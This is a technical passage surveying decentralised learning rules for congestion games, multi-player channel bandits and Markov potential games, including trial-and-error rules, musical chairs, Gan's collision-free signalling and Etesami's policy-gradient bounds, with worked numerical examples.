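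Like Young's trial-and-error theorem, this one requires interdependence. The opening example fails this condition, because nobody can change the cost of an agent on B. Marden, Young and Pao give a similar two-agent game in which one agent's payoff doesn't depend on the other. That agent settles on the action it prefers, and the pair can stay at an inefficient outcome.

If B instead costs its load plus 1, the condition holds, and sharing A is still an equilibrium, with a total cost of 4. With $M=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agents accept a split with probability 0.01 when they try one, and they accept sharing A with probability 0.0022. In the long run they use different machines in roughly 85% of rounds.

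### Waiting times

The constant $c$ must be at least the number of agents, because content agents need to stay put long enough for all the others to settle. With two agents, $c=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agents leave a settled state after about 5,000 rounds and then search for fewer than 100. With ten agents and $c=10$, each agent experiments with probability $10^{-20}$ per round. If they first settle in a state with high total cost, they stay there for about $10^{19}$ rounds.

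Pradelski and Young's rule allows much more frequent experiments. Content agents experiment with probability $\varepsilon$ and accept an improvement with a probability that rises with the saving. As in Young's rule, one bad round does not make them discontent, so they leave an equilibrium only after two experiments in close succession, which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, agents in an interdependent game with a pure equilibrium spend most rounds at a pure equilibrium with the lowest total cost. If the game has no pure equilibrium, they favour outcomes that combine a low total cost with a small gain from switching.

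The preference for low cost is weak, however. Discontent agents accept a cost $r$ with probability $\varepsilon^{F(r)}$, and the theorem requires $F(r)<1/(2n)$. The exponents of $n$ agents therefore add up to less than ½. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this means the agents are at most ten times as likely to accept one combination of actions as another. If $F(r)=0.08r$ in the last example, the two agents accept a split with probability 0.33 and sharing A with probability 0.23. Making them ten times as likely to accept the split would require $\varepsilon\approx3\times10^{-13}$, and leaving an equilibrium would then take on the order of $10^{25}$ rounds.

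These figures apply only when $\varepsilon$ is small. Pradelski and Young leave open whether agents that experiment more often would quickly reach a good approximate equilibrium in some classes of games.

*Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret, 2025) modifies rules of this kind so that an agent stops experimenting when it receives the best payoff anyone can get, provided agents know what that payoff is. If some combination of actions gives everyone that payoff, the agents reach such a combination with probability 1 and stay there forever. When payoffs are noisy, agents repeat each action for a fixed number of rounds, average the payoffs, and round the result to a coarse grid so that they do not react to small fluctuations.

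### One agent that does not follow the rule

Each rule is designed for settings where every agent uses it. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, study Marden, Young and Pao's rule when one agent does not follow it. If that agent always chooses at random and $\varepsilon$ is small, the others remain discontent in almost every round. Suppose agent 2 chooses at random between the two machines with costs equal to load (machine A) and load plus 1. Agent 1 then sees its cost keep changing, so it also chooses at random, and its average cost is 2. Its average cost would be 1.5 if it always used A.

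An agent can also exploit the rule. If agent 1 doubles the exponent in its acceptance probability, the agents minimise a weighted total that counts agent 1's cost twice. That total is 4 when agent 1 has A to itself and 5 when agent 2 does, so for small $\varepsilon$ agent 1 almost always gets A, the lower-cost machine. The unweighted total cost is still 3 in this game, but in a prisoner's dilemma that Shah and Marden analyse, the same change lowers the players' total payoff from 1 to 0.8.

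An agent can follow the common rule but feed it exaggerated payoffs. The others see only their own payoffs, so they respond as they would if the exaggerated ones were real. Shah and Marden prove that for every completely uncoupled rule that maximises total payoff in all interdependent games, some agent in some game gains by switching to another rule.

### Settling on separate channels

Sharing is often worse on radio channels, because two transmissions on the same channel can both fail. In the standard model, called a *multi-player bandit*, $m$ agents choose among $K$ channels, and an agent gets a channel's reward only if no other agent picked it. Regret here is how far the group's total reward falls below that of the best assignment.

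*Musical chairs*, a rule that Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak introduced in 2016, is for agents that can detect collisions and whose channels have the same average quality for everyone. All agents start together and go through three steps:

1. For a fixed number of rounds, each agent picks a channel uniformly at random. It records the average reward of each channel over rounds without a collision, and the share $q$ of rounds in which it collided.
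2. It estimates the number of agents. With $m$ agents, the chance of a collision is $1-(1-1/K)^{m-1}$, so the estimate is $1+\ln(1-q)/\ln(1-1/K)$, rounded to a whole number.
3. It picks at random among the $m$ channels that looked best, until it has one to itself, and then stays there.

Suppose two agents face three channels that deliver a packet 90%, 80% and 30% of the time. During the first step they collide in a third of the rounds, from which each correctly estimates that there are two agents. After 600 rounds, each has about 133 collision-free observations of every channel, enough to rule out the worst one with near certainty. They then need two more rounds on average to settle on different channels.

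They lose about 490 packets in the first step compared with the best assignment, and none afterwards. If the gap between the second and third channels were a tenth as large, they would need about 100 times as many rounds to tell those channels apart. If the first step's length grows in proportion to the logarithm of the horizon $T$, a wrong ranking becomes rare enough that expected regret is also logarithmic in $T$.

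### When a collision looks like a bad channel

Agents that can detect collisions can also use them to communicate. In Boursier and Perchet's scheme, an agent sends a 1 by moving onto the receiver's channel. But many devices learn only how much they transmitted, so when nothing gets through, they cannot tell whether the cause was a collision or a bad channel.

If channel qualities are stable, an agent can resolve the ambiguity by observing for longer. If every channel is known to work at least 30% of the time, an unshared channel will produce 20 zeros in a row with probability less than one in a thousand, so the agent can treat such a run as a sign of collisions. Gan (2026), in *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness*, lists several results that rely on such a minimum quality, or on a gap between channels, to obtain logarithmic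 or square-root regret. Hu and Pacchiano (2025), in *Meet Me at the Arm*, study channels that can serve several users up to an unknown capacity, and also achieve logarithmic regret without collision feedback.

Gan deals with the hardest case, in which channel qualities may change arbitrarily from round to round, though not in response to what the agents do. An adversary can keep a channel's reward at zero indefinitely, so no number of zeros proves a collision. But a positive reward proves that no collision occurred, and Gan builds a code from this fact. In each round, a common schedule specifies a random set of bits in the message. In some rounds, the sender avoids the receiver's channel if the set contains an odd number of ones, and in others if it contains an even number. Otherwise, the sender joins the receiver and causes a collision.

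Suppose the message is 101, and the receiver gets a positive reward in the following three rounds.

| Bits named | Sender stays away if the number of ones is | What the receiver learns |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | Odd | The first two bits differ |
| Second | Even | The second bit is 0 |
| First and third | Even | The first and third bits are equal |

Together these give 101. The receiver ignores every zero and waits for more positive rewards.

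An adversary can block the message by setting rewards to zero, but this also reduces the best assignment's reward. If $g$ channels have a positive reward in a round, the agents lose at most $g$, and the message makes progress with probability at least $g/(8mK)$. The expected loss per step of progress is therefore at most $8mK$, however long the message takes.

The agents also need few messages. One agent, the coordinator, explores by changing channels every round, while the others move only about $\sqrt{mT/K}$ times in total. The shared schedule comes from a published table that the adversary may read. The coordinator privately picks a row at random and tells the others the row number through their rewards.

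The best previous regret bound without collision information was of order $T^{3/4}$ for two agents, and researchers had conjectured that no bound below $T^{2/3}$ was possible. Gan disproves the conjecture and has verified the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. The table gives the main bounds for changing rewards, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Who learns | Collisions visible | Regret |
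|---|---|---|
| Central planner | No collisions | $\sqrt{mKT}$ |
| Two agents | Yes | $K^2\sqrt T$ |
| $m$ agents, before Gan | Yes | $m^{4/3}K^{2/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Two agents, before Gan | No | $KT^{3/4}$ |
| $m$ agents, before Gan | No | $mK^{3/2}T^{1-1/(2m)}$ |
| $m$ agents, Gan | No | $m^{3/2}\sqrt{KT}$ |

For ten agents, the exponent of $T$ falls from 0.95 to 0.5. The logarithms still matter a lot in practice. With 5 agents and 10 channels, the full bound drops below the trivial limit of $mT$ only after about 60 million rounds, even ignoring constants, and the constants in the proof include factors of more than a million.

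The agents also share a lot of knowledge in advance: the number of agents, channels and rounds, a synchronised clock, the table, and a distinct label for each agent. If the adversary can react to the agents' play, every strategy without shared random numbers has regret proportional to $T$, even when collisions are visible.

### Shared channels that agents value differently

When there are more agents than channels, some agents have to share. *Distributed learning in congested environments with partial information* (Leshem, Krishnamurthy and Boyarski, Bar-Ilan University and Cornell, 2024) studies agents that divide a channel's capacity equally. Agent $i$ gets $U_{i,r}/\ell$ on channel $r$ with $\ell$ users, and sees this payoff only with random noise. The value $U_{i,r}$ may differ between agents, and no agent knows it at the start. The aim is to find the allocation with the highest total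 payoff.

In one simulation, four agents share two channels worth 1 and 0.24 to each agent. If all use the first channel, each gets 0.25. None would move to the second for 0.24, so this is an equilibrium with a total of 1. If one agent moves anyway, the total rises to 1.24, but that agent could gain by going back. Agents that only look for an equilibrium would therefore leave the second channel empty.

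Leshem and colleagues divide time into epochs $j=1,2,\dots$, each with three phases:

1. *Estimate.* All agents visit each channel together for $j$ rounds, which shows each agent what the channel is worth when everyone uses it. For another $j$ rounds, each uses the first channel with probability ½. From the change in its average payoff, an agent estimates the number of agents $n$ and then its payoff on every channel at every load.
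2. *Negotiate.* The agents use Marden, Young and Pao's rule with moods, holding each action for a block of rounds to average out the noise. An agent infers the load from its average payoff and uses its estimated payoff to decide whether to become content.
3. *Exploit.* For $2^j$ rounds, each agent stays on the channel it used most often in the later part of the negotiation.

With a parameter $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the first two phases of epoch $j$ take about $j^{2+2\delta/3}$ rounds. The third phase, exploitation, doubles in length each epoch, so there are only about $\log_2T$ epochs, and the first two phases take at most order $(\log T)^{3+\delta}$ rounds in total. The chance of settling on a wrong allocation shrinks faster than $2^{-j}$, so mistakes during exploitation add less regret than the first two phases. Total regret against the best allocation is therefore of order $(\log T)^{3+\delta}$.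 The theorem assumes that the best allocation is unique, which is almost certain when the values are independent random draws from continuous distributions.

An agent needs no messages and no knowledge of $T$, but it must know that payoffs are inversely proportional to load, follow the same clock and schedule as everyone else, and use a small enough $\varepsilon$ and a constant $c$ above the number of agents. Agents keep estimates, moods and counts in addition to their current strategy, although Leshem and colleagues call the algorithm fully distributed.

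The number of agents is hard to estimate when it is large. With $n$ agents, the average payoff in the second part of phase 1 is $2(1-2^{-n})$ times the payoff when all agents are present. This ratio is 1.875 for 4 agents, but 1.99997 for 16 and 1.99998 for 17. If the noise is as large as the payoff, telling 16 agents from 17 takes tens of billions of observations.

Negotiation can also take a very long time. With 16 agents and two channels, the agents' actions and moods have $2^{32}$ combinations, and Leshem and colleagues note that the time to approach the long-run distribution may grow exponentially with the number of agents. The regret bound treats this time as a constant.

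Agents can speed up negotiation by using the load on a channel to signal whether they are content. All agents first use the same channel for a while, and then only the content ones do. If anyone is discontent, the load falls and the content agents' payoffs rise by a factor of at least $n/(n-1)$. This lets the agents count only the rounds in which everybody was content.

In simulations with four agents and randomly drawn channel values, the basic algorithm reached 93% efficiency on a scale from the worst allocation to the best. Random choice reached 85%, and agents that each ran a standard single-agent learning rule reached 82%. With 16 agents and two channels, the faster version's regret grew roughly in proportion to $\log T$. That simulation used $c=1.1$, although the theorem requires $c>16$.

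## Congestion games in which resources change state

In an ordinary repeated congestion game, a machine's cost depends only on its current users. But real machines are also affected by earlier use. If jobs arrive faster than a machine can process them, a queue forms and later users have to wait. An agent then has to judge each action by its long-run cost.

Even a single agent can choose badly if it considers only the current round's cost. Suppose machine B always costs 0.5, while machine A costs 0.6 when cold and 0.1 when warm. A is warm in the next round if the agent uses it now, and cold otherwise. When A is cold, B costs less in the current round. But if each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, always using B costs $0.5/(1-0.9)=5$ in total, while always using A costs $0.6+0.9\times1=1.5$.

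Other agents make this harder because their learning changes both the costs and the states that occur. If agent 2 starts to use A more often, agent 1 shares A more often and finds it in a different state in later rounds. If agent 1 relies on its past observations, it then misjudges both how often it will share A and what state A will be in.

### Markov games and their potentials

In a *Markov game*, agents see a state $s$ in each round and choose actions $a$. Agent $i$ pays $c_i(s,a)$, and the state and actions determine the probabilities of the next state. A *policy* $x_i$ gives agent $i$ a mixed strategy for every state. Its long-run cost is

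$$V_i(x)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t c_i(s^t,a^t)\Bigr],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If costs lie between 0 and 1, $V_i$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Nash equilibrium and exploitability keep their meanings, but with long-run costs in place of the costs of a single round.

*Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (2023) tests its method on a game with eight agents, four facilities and two states. The game enters the state with lower rewards if more than half the agents choose the same facility, and the state with higher rewards if they spread out evenly. Unlike drivers in traffic, these agents get higher rewards at a more crowded facility, so joining a crowd can raise an agent's reward now but reduce everyone's rewards later.

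In a *Markov potential game*, when one agent alone changes its policy, its long-run cost changes by the same amount as a single function $\Psi$ of all agents' policies. In an *approximate* Markov potential game, the two changes may differ by up to $\alpha$. If costs are between 0 and 1, every Markov game meets this definition with $\alpha=1/(1-\gamma)$ and a constant $\Psi$, so the definition is useful only for smaller $\alpha$.

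A game can be a congestion game in every state and still have no exact Markov potential. The natural candidate is the discounted sum of Rosenthal's potential. Within a round, when one agent switches actions, Rosenthal's potential changes by the same amount as that agent's cost. But the action also affects later states, where the potential includes other agents' costs. Suppose agent 1's use of B this round raises B's cost by 0.2 next round, when only agent 2 will use it. Agent 1's later costs stay the same, but the discounted potential rises by $0.2\gamma$.

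### Estimating the long-run cost

Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*, let each agent see only the state and its own payoff. The agents need not even know that others exist. In terms of costs, an agent keeps an estimate $q_i(s,\ell)$ of its long-run cost if it takes action $\ell$ in state $s$ and then returns to its policy. After it pays $r$ and the state becomes $s'$, it updates

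$$q_i(s,\ell)\leftarrow q_i(s,\ell)+\beta\Bigl[r+\gamma\sum_k x_i(k\mid s')\,q_i(s',k)-q_i(s,\ell)\Bigr],$$

where $\beta$ is a step size. If the agent with the cold machine already expects a long-run cost of 1 once A is warm, a round on cold A moves its estimate towards $0.6+0.9\times1=1.5$. It can thus learn that the higher immediate cost is worth paying.

The agent also moves its strategy for state $s$ slightly towards the action with the lowest estimate. Policy steps shrink faster than the steps for the estimates, so the estimates can adjust as other agents change their policies. The theorem guarantees that the policies converge with probability 1 to the set of Nash equilibria in every exact Markov potential game in which all states keep recurring, but it gives no convergence rate.

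The theorem needs a correction because each agent keeps choosing at random in a fixed share $\theta$ of rounds. Suppose there are two agents and only one state, machine A's cost equals its load, machine B always costs 1.05, and $\theta=0.2$. Even an agent whose policy is always B then uses A in 10% of rounds. A therefore costs the other agent at least 1.1 on average, and both agents learn the policy "always B". These policies are not an equilibrium, because if one agent really always used B, the other's cost on A would be 1. Switching to A would save only 0.05 per round, and a small enough $\theta$ would remove the problem in this game.

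### One observed cost per update

Etesami obtains a rate for agents that also see the state and their own cost. After visiting state $s$, agent $i$ updates its strategy for that state only:

$$x_i'(\ell\mid s)=\max\Bigl\{\frac{\zeta}{k},\ \lambda\,x_i(\ell\mid s)\,e^{-\eta\,r_i(s,\ell)/(1-\gamma)}\Bigr\}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of actions, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rule, called *projected natural policy gradient*, is exponential weights with a minimum probability of $\zeta/k$ for every action. A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities. In the experiments of *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021), agents using natural gradients learned much faster than agents using ordinary ones in a congestion game with changing states. With five or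 more agents, the ordinary method did not converge within 3,000 iterations.

$r_i(s,\ell)$ estimates the *advantage* of action $\ell$, which is how much the agent's long-run cost would rise if it took $\ell$ once and then returned to its policy. When the agent takes an action that had probability $x$ and incurs cost $c$, its new estimate is the importance-weighted estimate minus $c$, which equals $c(1/x-1)$ for that action and $-c$ for every other. The agent then mixes the new estimate into its running average with weight $\omega$ and cuts off extreme values.

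Suppose an agent that chooses A with probability 0.6 does so and incurs a cost of 0.5. Its new estimates are about 0.33 for A and −0.5 for B. If the running average starts at zero, with $\omega=0.1$ and $\eta/(1-\gamma)=0.1$, the probability of A falls to about 0.598.

In congestion games, Etesami uses only the immediate cost for $c$, so the agent never estimates the long-run effect of its actions. In the cold machine example, such an agent would learn to choose B whenever A is cold, because B's immediate cost is 0.5 and A's is 0.6.

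This shortcut is safe only if one agent hardly affects the state. Suppose that using A when it is cold warms it with probability $\delta$, and that leaving A unused for a round when it is warm cools it with the same probability. Then using cold A is worthwhile only if $\delta$ is above about 0.028. Below that, comparing immediate costs leads the agent to the right choice.

### Machines with independent states

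Cui and colleagues introduced the model that Etesami uses here, the *independent Markov congestion game*. Each resource has its own state, and the probabilities of its next state depend only on its current state and load. For example, a road with more cars may be more likely to have an accident, which delays drivers in later rounds.

Let $\delta$ be the most that one extra user can change the probability of any set of next states of a resource. If each action uses at most $q$ resources, Etesami proves that the discounted Rosenthal potential is accurate up to

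$$\alpha=\frac{4nq\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

and that using immediate costs biases the estimated advantages by at most $4nq\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. (The advantages here refer to the potential, not to the agent's own cost.) Neither expression depends on the number of states.

However, both require a very small $\delta$. With 10 agents, one machine per agent and $\gamma=0.9$, $\alpha$ is below the trivial value of 10 only if $\delta$ is below about 0.0028. Etesami expects $\delta$ to be small in large systems because each agent matters less there. But the formulas contain $n\delta$, so the errors disappear as the system grows only if each agent's influence shrinks faster than $1/n$.

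The main application is job scheduling. Users repeatedly send jobs to shared machines, and they see every machine's state but only their own delay. A machine's state may describe its queue, workload or processing conditions.

The theorem is poorly suited to queues. If a machine processes a fixed number of jobs per round, one extra job always makes the queue longer in the next round, so $\delta=1$. Random processing lowers $\delta$, but not enough. If the number of jobs leaving a long queue in each round follows a Poisson distribution with mean 100, $\delta$ is still about 0.04, more than ten times the limit in the example. The guarantee is better suited to conditions that one job rarely changes, such as a machine's wear or temperature.

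### Episodes and continuous play

In the episodic version of the rule, agents keep their policies fixed until every state has occurred a set number of times. They then average their estimates and update their strategies for all states at once. Over $T$ episodes, the average exploitability falls like $T^{-1/4}$, apart from errors that do not shrink. More accurate estimates require longer episodes, so $T$ episodes take about $T^{3/2}$ rounds, and the rate over $R$ rounds is $R^{-1/6}$.

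In the fully online version, agents update after every round of a single continuing run, and the rate is $T^{-2/15}$. A small $\omega$ reduces noise but makes the running average slower to follow changes in the other agents' policies. Etesami balances the two by setting $\omega$ near $T^{-2/5}$ and $\eta$ near $T^{-3/5}$, which makes the average squared error of the estimates about $T^{-2/5}$. The minimum probability $\zeta$ is about $T^{-2/15}$. Rare actions have less reliable estimates, so the error's contribution to exploitability is about

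$$\sqrt{T^{-2/5}/\zeta}=T^{-2/15}.$$

Exploration itself adds an amount of the same order.

Halving $T^{-2/15}$ takes about 181 ($2^{7.5}$) times as many rounds, and reducing it tenfold takes about 32 million times as many. The table compares the methods on only the part of the error that shrinks.

| Method | Who chooses the actions | Average exploitability after $T$ rounds | Increase in rounds to halve it |
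|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Central planner | $T^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| Etesami, episodic | Agents, in shared episodes | $T^{-1/6}$ | 64 times |
| Etesami, fully online | Agents, in every round | $T^{-2/15}$ | 181 times |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | Agents, in every round | No rate | Unknown |

### Errors that do not vanish

Three errors remain however long the agents play:

- the mismatch $\alpha$ between the potential and the agents' long-run costs;
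- the bias of the advantage estimates;
- an error that grows with a single agent's influence on the next state.

The general online bound includes the term $\alpha^{2/15}$ multiplied by a large constant. Even when the mismatch $\alpha$ is one millionth, $\alpha^{2/15}$ is about 0.16. When the potential is a discounted sum over rounds, as in the congestion model, a modified analysis replaces $\alpha^{2/15}$ with $\alpha$. All three errors in the congestion model go to zero as $\delta$ does.

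The episodic rate also depends on these errors. In the general theorem, the constant in front of $T^{-1/4}$ grows without limit as the mismatch and the bias go to zero, because the amount of exploration depends on them. Etesami avoids this with another choice of parameters, which gives a rate of $T^{-1/6}$ in episodes. This corresponds to $T^{-1/9}$ in rounds, which is slower than the online rate.

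The number of states affects the online bound through the factor $\sqrt{H/p}$, although Etesami notes that the number itself appears only inside logarithms. Here $H$ and $p$ are such that, from any starting point, each state occurs within $H$ rounds with probability at least $p$. At most $H$ different states can occur in $H$ rounds, so $H/p$ is at least the number of states. Ten machines with two conditions each have 1,024 joint states, so the factor is at least 32. Each agent also has to store a separate strategy for every joint state.

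Even in the smallest case, with two agents, two machines that each have two conditions, and $\gamma=0.9$, the shrinking part of the bound takes about ten billion rounds to fall below the largest possible exploitability, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### What a central planner can do

For the same kind of resources, Cui and colleagues give a centralised method that avoids the exponential number of joint states. A planner estimates the costs and state changes of each resource separately, using all agents' observations. It treats rarely observed combinations as better than they have looked so far, so it tries them more often. It then works backwards from the last round of an episode to calculate an approximate equilibrium, and tells every agent what to do.

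The average exploitability falls to zero at a rate of $T^{-1/2}$, even if a single agent has a large effect on the next state. The main term of the bound grows with the number of states summed over the resources, which is 20 for the ten machines.

The planner needs control over all agents, and the system has to return to the same initial state after each episode. Etesami adds that the planner has to solve a large game at every update, which takes a lot of computation. The online version needs no planner or restarts, but its guarantee is slower and only useful when the agents' influence on the machines is weak.

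### Does a shared state count as own information?

Strictly speaking, these rules are not fully distributed, because an agent learns about more than its own costs from the state. If machine B's queue has grown and agent 1 did not use B, agent 1 knows that another agent did.

The state can also coordinate the agents, as a shared coin flip would. For example, one agent can learn to use A when the machines are cool and B when they are hot, while another learns the reverse.

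The online agents also need more memory than a fully distributed rule allows, because each agent stores a running average for every action in every state in addition to its strategy. Setting $\omega=1$ would remove this memory, but the proof requires a small $\omega$ to control the noise. With fixed parameters, an agent need not count rounds, but someone must choose the parameters in advance from the planned number of rounds, the number of agents, and limits on how the states change. Maheshwari and colleagues' agents must also count their visits to each state and action.

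A user who cannot see the queues at other machines has less information than any of these theorems assume. Maheshwari and colleagues leave open what their rule does when agents have incomplete information about the state.
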